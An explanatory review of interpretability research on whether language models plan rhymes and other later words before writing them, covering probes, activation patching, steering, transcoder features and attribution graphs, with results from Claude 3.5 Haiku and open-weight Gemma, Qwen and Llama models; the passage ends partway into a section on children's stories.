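# Causal Evidence That Language Models Plan Content Before Writing It

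## What a plan inside a language model would be, and how to test for one

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. A program writes a sentence by picking one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. Each step chooses only the next token. Yet models write rhymed verse and working computer code, in which earlier words often make sense only because of later ones.

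One possible explanation is that the network already represents a later word while producing the words before it, and that this representation makes the model choose words that lead to the later one. Researchers call this latent or implicit planning, to distinguish it from plans that a model writes out before it answers. The strongest evidence on this question comes from experiments that change the internal state of a running network and measure how the output changes.

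### How a model writes one token at a time

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers usually thousands long, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position, so each vector is a running total, usually called the residual stream.

A layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms whatever has arrived at the current position and has no access to any other. If h(ℓ, t) stands for the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ, the update (without its normalisation step) is

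h′(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + Attention( h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t) )

h(ℓ, t) = h′(ℓ, t) + MLP( h′(ℓ, t) )

After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the newest position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of where in a model's weights its abilities sit, describes this step in essentially the same way. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this second step. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The program then samples a token at random from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding.

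At every position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the current position's query with the keys of all positions so far, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the current position. A mask blocks every later position, so the table of attention weights is lower triangular, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes.

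Because of the mask, adding a token to the end of the text changes nothing at earlier positions. Software takes advantage of this with a key-value cache, which Hugging Face's documentation page *Caching* describes. The program stores each layer's keys and values, appends those of each new token, and runs only the newest token through the layers. Some models keep only a sliding window of recent positions, so old entries eventually drop out of the cache, but later tokens never rewrite them.

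### What the architecture permits

Suppose a network has 60 layers, and a representation of some later word first appears in the residual stream at position t after layer 40. Later positions can read that representation through attention only in layers 41 to 60, because heads in the earlier layers read the residual stream as it was before the representation appeared. The representation may also affect which token the program samples next, and that token then enters the bottom of the network as new input. This is the only way information from the upper layers can reach the lower ones. At a position inside the prompt, the next token is already fixed, so the representation can affect later positions only through attention.

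A plan in a transformer would be a representation that the network computes at one position and later positions read through the cache. That representation stays the same even if the sampled words depart from the plan, so changing the plan would require a new representation at a later position.

The architecture also suggests where to look for a plan. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes the last input position as the natural place for any computation that depends on the whole input, because only that position can attend to all of it. In experiments on planning, the token at that position is often a line break or a question mark, just before the model's output begins.

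None of this makes a plan necessary. The prompt's words also remain in the cache, and a model can use them at any later step.

### Improvisation and planning

In an example couplet from *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), the prompt supplies the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the model continues with "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

A language model could reach the rhyme "night" by improvising. It would write "and hoped that dawn would end the" using only grammar and sense, without having chosen an ending. At the last position, attention heads would retrieve the sound of "fright" from the first line, the model would combine that sound with the meaning of the unfinished phrase, and "night" would get the highest logit. If the model planned instead, it would represent "night", or at least the sound "-ight", at the line break, before writing any of the second line.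 That representation would then raise the probability of "dawn" and "end" because those words lead up to "night".

A model can write the same couplet whether it planned the rhyme or improvised it. A high rate of successful rhymes is also weak evidence of planning, since English has so many words ending in "-ight" that an improvising model will often find one that fits.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn the distinction into two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a token or concept that

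1. causes the model to output that token or concept at position n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to output a context that licenses it, meaning words that prepare for it and make it fit (backward planning).

Requiring k to exceed 1 rules out ordinary next-token prediction, which every language model does. The second condition is harder to meet. Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to illustrate how a model could do forward planning without backward planning. A model may well represent "Austin" already at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. But the model would still produce "is", because predicting that word doesn't require any knowledge of the capital.

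Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, define the same two terms differently. In forward planning, a model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. They call planning successful when the representations causally contribute to the goal token and the intermediate tokens raise that token's likelihood. A model that encoded "night" at the line break and never used it would therefore meet their definition of forward planning, but not of successful planning. It would fail Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, although the two groups agree on what a full demonstration needs.

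Maar and colleagues measure whether words "license" an ending, since this is hard to judge by eye. They delete the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then have the model fill in that word again. Even without the first line to rhyme with, "and hoped that dawn would end the" should lead to "-ight" words more often than chance if the line was built towards them.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) give a third version in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They require an internal component that points to the future token. Suppressing this component at an earlier position must change the next token and at least one token on the way, and remove the future token from the output. If the component matters only at the position just before the future token appears, they call it improvisation. Their test is easy to automate. It is looser than Hanna and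 Ameisen's in one respect, because it checks that the tokens on the way change but not that they fit the future token.

### Why reading a future word out of the model is not enough

The simplest way to look for a plan is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from internal states. Ma and Rui use the standard linear form,

P(later word) = softmax( W·h(ℓ, t) + b ),

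and fit the matrix W and the vector b on states from many prompts, paired with the words that the model went on to produce. If the probe does well on new prompts, information about the later word is present at that layer and position.

Finding information about later output in a model's internal state is only weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead from a single state, though the task requires no planning. Ma and Rui describe how the same thing might happen with verse. If attention heads at the line break attend strongly to the rhyme word, the state there will contain the rhyme's sound as a by-product, whether or not any later computation uses it. A flexible enough probe can also memorise its training labels, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model.

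Hanna and Ameisen tested models on a task that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals, usually 600 or more cases in total, and trained a probe on the state at the last token of the prompt to predict which animal would appear. For Meta's open model Llama-3 8B, the probe reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. Guessing among four animals would give about 0.25. They then replaced the state at that position, in all layers at once, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal did not change.

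This is good evidence that the state at the last token does not control the choice. It does not rule out that the information sits at several positions, because later tokens could still read the unaltered opening sentence from the cache. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that there is a plan here at all, because the sentences do not prepare for the animal. One of them introduces a "small, curious fox", and many animals can be small and curious.

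Ma and Rui found a similar gap when they tested Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, two large open models, on couplets. Probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word far better than probes a few tokens later, but replacing the state at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme.

### Patching and steering

The replacement in these experiments is activation patching. It takes three runs of the network. Researchers run it on a "clean" prompt, run it on a "corrupt" prompt that calls for a different ending, and then run it on the clean prompt again with one state swapped:

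h_clean(ℓ, t) ← h_corrupt(ℓ, t)

The model then uses the substituted value to compute the layers above ℓ at that position and everything at later positions that depends on it. If the output moves substantially towards the corrupt prompt's rhyme, Ma and Rui call that position and layer a causally active planning site.

Suppose a toy model's state at the line break consists of two numbers, one for "-ight" and one for "-ain", which reach the end of the line unchanged as the logits of "night" and "rain", the only two words available. After a first line ending in "fright", the state is (3, 1), so the probability of "night" is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88. After a first line ending in "pain", the state is (0, 2). Patching this second state into the first run lowers the probability of "night" to e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²), or 0.12.

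What a patching result means depends on where researchers patch. A successful patch at the word "fright" would be weak evidence of planning, because a model that improvises also uses that word to find its rhyme. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. Patching also transfers the whole state, including anything about topic, mood or metre, so a successful patch shows that the position matters but not which content is responsible.

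Steering is more selective. Researchers construct a vector that stands for a difference they care about and add it to the state. Maar and colleagues average the states at one position over many first lines in one rhyme family, do the same for another family, and take the difference:

s = m · ( mean of h(ℓ, t) over "-ain" lines − mean of h(ℓ, t) over "-ight" lines )

h(ℓ, t) ← h(ℓ, t) + s

The topics of the individual lines largely cancel out in the averages, and the rhyme remains. Maar and colleagues add the vector at a single token and set the multiplier m to 1.5, because slightly stronger pushes gave more consistent results. Suppose the difference of the means in the made-up model is (−2, 2). With m = 1, the state (3, 1) becomes (1, 3), and the probability of "night" falls from 0.88 to 0.12. With m = 1.5, it falls to 0.02.

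Maar and colleagues report a real case much like this. A first line ends in "brick", and without steering, Google's model Gemma2 9B ends the second with "every trick". Where that phrase begins, its first token leads the first token of the alternative "sun and rain" by 2.6 logits, or odds of about 13 to 1. After steering towards "-ain" at the line break, the alternative leads by 5.48 logits, or about 240 to 1. These tokens come before the rhyming word, so steering affects the words leading up to the rhyme, as backward planning requires.

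The researchers then used patching. They left the line break unchanged and replaced the outputs of just two attention heads, at the position where the phrase begins, with those heads' outputs from the steered run. The alternative now led by 4.61 logits, so the two heads accounted for 89 per cent of the shift. Recovering most of the shift does not always make the alternative more probable than the original token. In another couplet, the same patch recovered 66 per cent of the shift, but the original token was still nearly three times as probable as the alternative.

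### Features and suppression

Both methods need a second set of prompts for contrast. When testing whether a model has a plan for a particular word, it helps to find the part of the model's state that represents that word. Single neurons rarely work for this, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks to break a model's activity into features, which are directions or units that each tend to represent one recognisable thing.

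The auxiliary network in most of the planning studies with features is a transcoder, which imitates an MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and computes

z = f( E·x + b ), ŷ = D·z + c

where each entry of z is the activity of one feature and ŷ is the imitation of the MLP's output. Training rewards a close imitation and penalises having many features active at once. Hanna and Ameisen work with transcoders that have 163,840 features each, one transcoder per layer, of which very few are active on any given token. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose logits it raises. Hanna and Ameisen report that the features behind planned words seem to represent the word in general, in any context. If such a feature amounts to a plan, then, it does so because it is active before the word is due and affects what comes out in the meantime.

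Suppression reduces such a feature and leaves the others alone. The experimenter changes z to z′ and adds the resulting difference to the MLP's output:

Δ = D·( z′ − z )

In the made-up model, the state (3, 1) could consist of a "night" feature with activity 3 and a "rain" feature with activity 1. Setting the "night" feature to zero gives (0, 1) and lowers the probability of "night" from 0.88 to 0.27. Reversing its sign instead gives (−3, 1) and a probability of 0.02. Nainani and colleagues use a similar method, subtracting a multiple α of the feature's direction from the residual stream. In the made-up model, an α of 2 would change the state to (1, 1) and make the two words equally likely.

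Suppression experiments are informative in a way that steering experiments are not, because researchers suppress a feature without supplying a replacement. Whatever appears instead comes from the model's own alternatives. For example, when researchers suppressed "rabbit" features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

Researchers differ in how strongly they change a feature's value. Hanna and Ameisen set planning features to zero where the model had succeeded, to see whether this would hurt performance, and multiplied them by five where it had failed, to see whether this would help. Others use negative values, because a transcoder captures only part of what an MLP computes and zeroing a feature can leave some of the representation intact. But a strongly negative value may put the network in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Nainani and colleagues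 mark a case as "can't say" when suppression yields nonsense, and also when the supposed plan is for a word already in the prompt, since the feature may then only reflect attention to that word. Hanna and Ameisen ran a control with equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally hurt performance, but boosting them never improved it. Such controls help rule out general damage to the network, but not the possibility that an edit merely biases the output towards a word.

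### Attribution graphs

A researcher with hundreds of thousands or millions of features needs a way to find the few worth suppressing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs for this purpose. They replace the model's MLPs with a trained cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The resulting copy of the model is rough by itself. On a small 18-layer model, the largest version's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. For any single prompt, however, they add correction terms for the remaining error and hold the attention weights at their original values, which makes the copy's output match the model's exactly.

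The graph shows how the output on that prompt came about. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the correction terms and the output logits. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them, summed over all direct paths. A feature with activity 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1 to its target, and the contributions arriving at a feature add up to its input. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten at a cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained. An arrow from a "night" feature at the line break to the word "dawn" in the second line would be the signature of backward planning.

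Such an arrow is still a hypothesis. The correction terms have no interpretation, and because attention is held fixed, the graph cannot explain why an attention head attended to particular positions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They test what a graph suggests by suppressing or injecting the features in the original model. Within the layers where they hold the edited features fixed, the direct effects agree with the graph by construction, so they give the most weight to changes in the words that the model produces.

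## Claude 3.5 Haiku and the planned rhyme

The first causal evidence of planning in a commercial language model came from a single rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model, using greedy decoding, wrote the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

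According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan.

### From the rhyme to the candidate words

To see how the model chose its rhyme, Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph backwards from the output "rabbit", the seventh word of the line. An important group of features turned out to be active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The main path runs as follows:

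1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
3. The candidate features activate "say 'rabbit'" features at "starving", the last position before the rhyme.
4. The "say 'rabbit'" features raise the logit of "rabbit".

The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, such as "grab", and a late feature that lowers the logit of "rabbit" while raising the logits of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like the last one regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure.

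The features in steps 2 and 3 differ. Those at the line break seem to be ordinary features for the word, much like those that respond when the model reads about rabbits. A "say" feature is closer to the output. Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the researchers, describes a "say 'habit'" feature in the Latent Space podcast interview *The Utility of Interpretability*. In the texts that activate it most, the next word is always "habit", and the feature raises the logit of the fragment "hab". This difference may explain how the model can represent "rabbit" at the line break without starting the line with it.

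The graph describes the replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that even the graphs they chose to publish depend substantially on the correction terms. The graph shows that information moved from the line break to "starving", but not why the attention heads at "starving" attended to the line break. How the model retrieves its plan when the rhyme is due therefore remains unexplained.

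The researchers also group features by hand, so one "rabbit" box in a simplified diagram may represent several features with similar roles. They settled on labels and groups before measuring the effect of any edit and therefore could not adjust the labels to suit the results.

### Changing the last word

In the first set of tests, Lindsey and colleagues kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and edited the model's activity only at the line break before them. Without an edit, the model completed the line with "rabbit" 81 per cent of the time and "habit" 19 per cent. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features by setting them to minus ten times their original activity, "habit" rose to 95 per cent and "rabbit" fell to 2 per cent. This lowered the odds of "rabbit" over "habit" by a factor of about 200.

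"His hunger was like a starving habit" makes little sense. The preceding words made an animal the likely ending, but the edit at the line break had a stronger effect on the final word.

When the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit", no clear third candidate emerged. The most common completions were "crab, it" at 7 per cent, "rat" at 6 per cent, and "bandit" and "savage" at 3 per cent each. This result gives no evidence that the model had planned more than two words at the line break.

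Suppressing the rhyme features instead gave "jaguar" (35 per cent) and "cobra" (21 per cent), which suit a starving animal but do not rhyme. It also cut the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of its normal level, as predicted from the graph. When features for rhymes with "ee" were also injected, the top words were still animals but had the new rhyme: "chimpanzee" (42 per cent), "flea" (10 per cent) and "monkey" (9 per cent).

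The rhyme edits are weaker evidence of planning than the "rabbit" edit. An improvising model could also store the sound "it" at the line break and retrieve it at the last word, so changing the stored sound would change its rhyme too. Suppressing "rabbit" removes one particular word but leaves the sound in place. The ending still changes, which suggests that the model had already narrowed its choice to particular words.

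In the last test of this set, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. The feature responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. The most common completions were "green" (17 per cent), "gremlin green" (14) and "rat's green" (10). In the last two, the model added a noun for "starving" to describe before writing "green".

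This edit needed multipliers of 15 in both directions, well outside the range that ordinary text would produce. Lindsey and colleagues also took their technique from Ameisen and colleagues, who keep the attention weights at their unedited values during suppression experiments. If the couplet tests did the same, they leave out any effect the edit would have had on those weights.

### The same edit at other positions

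Next, Lindsey and colleagues repeated the "green" edit at each token in turn, pushing the "rabbit" and "habit" features down and the "green" feature up. Each time, they measured the probability that the line would end in "green". Only the edit at the line break had any effect.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, explains why the edit's location matters. An edit right next to the rhyme can bias the next token directly, so it would work even on a model that improvises. An edit at the line break comes several tokens too early for that, so it has to change something that later positions use. If the "green" edit only biased the output directly, it should have worked at least as well near the end of the line, where less computation remains between the edit and the rhyme.

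The graph suggests why it did not. The "green" feature represents the word, but a different set of features at the last position turns a represented word into an output. The comparison between positions is not quite even, however, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break. At other positions there were no planned words to suppress, so the edit could only add "green".

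Lindsey and colleagues ran this comparison on one poem. They report the multipliers for their other edits to the couplet but not for this one. Both the model and the transcoder are proprietary, and Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result from end to end. He did not find the effect at the line break in his own tests on four much smaller open models.

### The words before the rhyme

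All of these tests concern the last word, so they bear on forward planning but not on backward planning.

An attribution graph explains only one output token, so Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph for the word "like". In it, the same "rabbit" features activate a group of features for comparisons, which normally respond just before phrases such as "like a". Two other groups are also active, one for prepositional phrases that end in a noun and one for approaching the end of a rhyming line. According to this graph, the model wrote "like" partly because a comparison is a good way to arrive at "rabbit".

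The researchers tested this by keeping only "His hunger was" and suppressing "rabbit" at the line break. The model continued with "a powerful habit". The new ending no longer contains a comparison, and its adjective, "powerful", suits "habit".

This is the most direct evidence of backward planning in the study. If the model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, the edit should not have made it drop "like", because the first line and the opening of the second were unchanged. However, the evidence is one continuation of one line, and it depends on a reader's judgement that "a powerful" prepares for "habit". Lindsey and colleagues did not check this judgement with a measure like that of Maar and colleagues.

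### Writing the whole line again

In a larger test, Lindsey and colleagues had the model write the entire second line after each edit. They drew 500 samples per edit and estimated how often each final word appeared.

| Edit at the line break | Most common last words | One of the sampled lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22% | "His love for veggies was quite a habit" |
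| Suppress "rabbit" | "it" 44%, "habit" 26%, "rabbit" 2% | "His hunger was a constant habit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "it" 30%, five others at 1% each | "delighted that the soil had sent a gift" |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | "green" 73%, "sheen" 3%, "red" 2% | "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green" |
| Suppress rhymes with "it" | "blabber" 5%, "grabber" 4%, "bar" 3% | "This rabbit was notoriously a grabber" |
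| Suppress rhymes with "it", inject rhymes with "ee" | "glee" 14%, "see" 5%, "be" 3% | "Just to show how nimble he could be" |

Greedy decoding produces the line ending in "rabbit", but only 22 per cent of unedited samples end that way. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, and the model can end the line with either word. A third of the sampled lines end in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". Lindsey and colleagues describe no planned-word feature for these endings, so the model may have improvised them, or planned them with features they did not identify.

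Suppression reliably removes "rabbit", but what replaces it depends on whether the test keeps the start of the line. When it does, the model turns to "habit", its second candidate. Anthropic's summary and the journalist Billy Perrigo's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* both describe this result. When the model writes the whole line, "habit" falls from 34 to 26 per cent, a larger drop than chance would usually produce with 500 samples, while "it" and rarer endings become more common.

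Suppressing "rabbit" also did not remove rabbits from the poem. One of the resulting lines is "The rabbit knew he really craved it". A single line proves little, but it fits the idea that the features at the line break mainly affect how the line ends.

The "green" edit was the most effective, with nearly three quarters of the lines ending in "green", even though the researchers injected the feature with a multiplier of only 5 this time. However, part of the effect looks like a more general push towards the word. Lindsey and colleagues print four lines from this test that end in "sheen" or "red", and all four have "green" in the middle, for example "delighted by its orange-green sheen".

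Other signs suggest that the stronger edits disturbed more than the choice of rhyme. The printed lines for the "green" edit and for suppressing both candidates all begin in lower case, unlike the unedited ones. With both candidates suppressed, the six listed endings account for only 35 per cent of the lines, compared with 93 per cent for the four listed for the unedited model.

### Twenty-five other poems

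Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the carrot couplet by injecting the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. They do not break the figure down, but since 70 per cent of 25 is not a whole number, it probably counts each word in each poem separately, which would make 35 successes out of 50.

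One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and the model's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the researchers injected "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." When they injected "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." In the Latent Space interview, Ameisen says that changing only the last word would have given "illuminating the peaceful green", which makes no sense. Instead, the model wrote a different line that could end in "green". Ameisen also says that the researchers suppressed "night" in this example as well as adding "green", a step the paper does not mention for the 25 poems.

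Some successes are less convincing. For a poem about a bot named Claude, "Whose responses were never flawed", the model wrote the line "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads up to "green". Another line listed as a success ends in "hare", although the injected word was "rabbit". This could be an error in the table, or the researchers may have counted close synonyms.

None of the injected endings in the published examples rhymes with the first line. The 70 per cent figure therefore measures how reliably a word injected at the line break controls the ending, even when it does not rhyme, and not how often the model plans an ending unaided. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, but do not state how many poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for the planned words in the other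 half, or that the model may not always plan, but their data cannot distinguish these explanations.

The choice of examples also limits the result. The published cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and make claims only about the specific examples, although they think planning in poems is probably more widespread. Studying more examples is slow. Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

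Researchers who use open models can test many more couplets, and their results only partly agree with those from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, found forward planning in the larger Qwen-3 models but little sign of backward planning.

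## Couplets in open-weight models

At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, two groups presented tests of rhyming in open-weight models, which anyone can download, and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters (written "1B" in a model's name). Hanna and Ameisen found that even large models "seldom plan far ahead" in couplets.

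### Steering one token in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1B to 32B parameters. They tested almost every model in both a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight", "-ing" and "-oat", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines from each family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. In some families too many lines ended in the same word, so they replaced those lines with a more balanced set, which made the vectors work better.

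Maar and colleagues steered each model with a vector, the difference between its average states for two rhyme families. They computed this vector at every layer, at both the last word of the first line and the line break. For each model and each of 20 pairs of families, they kept the layer and position with the largest intended effect. They then added the vector at that single token and sampled 50 second lines for each test line. This gave 1,000 steered couplets per pair, which they compared with 1,000 unsteered couplets per family.

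The steered rhyme rate is the share of second lines whose last word belongs to the new rhyme family. In most models, it was close to the model's rhyme rate without steering. It was much lower only in the models that rhymed worst, the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. For the most capable models, a vector computed from a few example lines, or even from one pair, was often enough to steer the rhyme.

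The result also holds without averaging. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers built a vector from two features of a sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder and reconstructs a model's state at one layer. One feature responds to words that rhyme with "deep" and the other to words that rhyme with "night". After a first line ending in "weep", adding the difference between the two features at the line break produced an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. One of these lines was "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night."

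How strongly a steered rhyme supports planning depends on where the steering was applied. Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers, but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the line break. Success at the last word is weak evidence of planning, because an improvising model would also get its rhyme sound from that word. So for most of the 23 models, the case for planning depends on how steering affects the words before the rhyme.

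### The regeneration test

One couplet from Gemma2 9B begins "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Without steering, the model continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The two lines diverge at the third word, four words before the rhyme. After "Soaring above", the unsteered model gives "where" a logit 14.5 higher than "bathed", or odds of about 2 million to 1. Steering at the line break puts "bathed" ahead by 3.39, or about 30 to 1. The new words also suit the new ending, since "golden" often comes before "light".

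To see how common such early changes are, the researchers ran each model over its own unsteered second lines, with and without steering, and compared its predictions at every token. They counted how often the most probable next token changed, and how often the two distributions had a Kullback–Leibler divergence above 1. This quantity measures how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p:

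D(p, q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

If only two words are available and steering lowers the probability of one from 0.88 to 0.12, the divergence is about 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1. In a couplet by Gemma3 27B, steering the rhyme from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most probable word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all". The divergence was still below 1 at that point but rose above it later in the line.

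The researchers use a regeneration test to check whether the changed earlier words prepare for the new rhyme, since the change alone does not show this. The model refills the last word of its second line without seeing the first line, and the researchers count how often the new word belongs to the intended rhyme family.

In the example, the model would receive only "Soaring above bathed in a golden". Nothing in this text indicates a rhyming poem, and the token that carried the steering vector is gone. If the model still tends to supply "light", the remaining words must be the reason. "Soaring above where true joy will" makes "sing" less predictable, because "be" or "reign" would also fit.

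Some refilled words will belong to the intended rhyme family by chance. Maar and colleagues estimate this chance rate from how often the other nine families appear. All the models exceeded it on unsteered lines. On steered lines, refilled words belonged to the new family nearly as often as they belonged to the original family on unsteered lines. In Gemma3 27B, the two rates were also close for individual rhyme families.

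The test is good evidence that steering does more than replace the last word. But a model could beat chance even if only a minority of its lines led towards their rhymes. The vector may also carry meaning as well as sound. Many common "-ight" words concern light and darkness, so an average over 85 such lines could push the model towards that subject, which might be enough to produce a line about something golden. This explanation is less plausible for families such as "-oat" and "-ip", whose words share no obvious theme.

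Some of the published lines show hardly any preparation for the rhyme. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one unsteered line from Gemma2 9B reads "And stood for years, a testament to stick." When the researchers steered towards "-ore" with a vector taken from a trained probe, one line read "And stood for years, a testament to yore." The model used the same words before both rhymes, and those words don't lead naturally to "stick".

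### Qwen-3 on 985 first lines

Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6B to 14B parameters. They used a larger Qwen-3 model to write first lines on 43 topics and kept 985 of the lines. Each model then completed every couplet by greedy decoding. A couplet counted as rhyming if the last words of its two lines had the same vowel and final consonants in a pronouncing dictionary.

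The 14B model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if vowel-only rhymes such as "craze" and "page" count. The smaller models did worse. After "Whispers of wind through the emerald trees," the 0.6B model did not rhyme, ending its line with "the water's edge", but the 4B model did, with "Singing the hush of a summer breeze." The 14B model missed an exact rhyme with "Softly they sing as the daylight decreases."

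Hanna and Ameisen looked for a plan at the end of the first line, in the features that represent the rhyme's sound. Qwen-3 has separate features for the vowel and the final consonant of a sound such as "-ayed", rather than a single feature for the whole sound, so the researchers wrote a rule to find both kinds. A feature counts if the ten tokens that activate it most are short, are not mostly the same word, and include at least seven that start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. Most features the rule finds are correct, but it misses many others.

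Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the couplet's own rhyme features by −3, then added, at the same place, 7 times the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet with a different sound. In the larger models, about 40 per cent of the resulting lines had the new rhyme, or up to 60 per cent counting vowel-only rhymes. They consider this forward planning, and note that 40 per cent is not far below the normal rhyme rate of 60 per cent. However, the steered rate and the normal rate come from different sets of couplets, because they steered only couplets that the model had already rhymed.

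They also checked whether steering changed the words before the rhyme more than random variation would. For each couplet, they measured how many tokens the steered line shared with the original before the two diverged. As a baseline, they sampled lines at a temperature of 1.0, drawing each token from the model's unmodified probabilities. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steered lines diverged from the original no sooner than these samples did. In the 8B and 14B models, they diverged sooner, even though the steered model chose its most probable token at every step. Steering therefore affects the words before the rhyme in the larger models, but this comparison doesn't show whether the new words suit the new rhyme.

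### Swapping the words before the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered versions of each couplet's second line. They kept the first line and had the model complete each version, both with and without steering towards the new rhyme.

| Words before the rhyme | Steering | Rhyme they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the steered line | On | New | About the same as with the original words |
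| From the original line | On | New | About the same as with the steered words |
| From the steered line | Off | Original | Near 60% |
| From the original line | Off | Original | Near 100% |

If a model plans backwards, the words it writes under steering should make the new rhyme more likely. In the earlier example, "bathed in a golden" should lead to "light" more often than "where true joy will" does. But when steered, Qwen-3 was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after words written for the old rhyme as after words written for the new one.

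The results without steering look more favourable to planning, but the selection of couplets could explain them. The original rhyme was much less common after the steered words than after the original ones, as expected if the steered words prepare for a different sound. However, the researchers had selected couplets in which the original words led to a successful rhyme, so the rate for those words was bound to be near 100 per cent, and almost any other line would do worse. They conclude that the models lack strong backward planning, although the 8B and 14B models came slightly closer to it than the smaller ones.

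This test could still miss a small lean towards the new rhyme in the words before the last one. The edit amplifies the new rhyme's features sevenfold and remains active while the model chooses the last word. If the edit largely determines that word by itself, the preceding words can have little effect on it.

### Steering towards a single word in children's stories

In most of the couplets that Hanna and Ameisen examined closely, the model retrieved the rhyme's sound only near the end of the second line. In a few couplets by the 14B model, they found a "say" feature that was active before its word was due, such as "say 'night'" before the model wrote "in the night". They suspected that the model might use such features to plan short phrases instead of whole lines.

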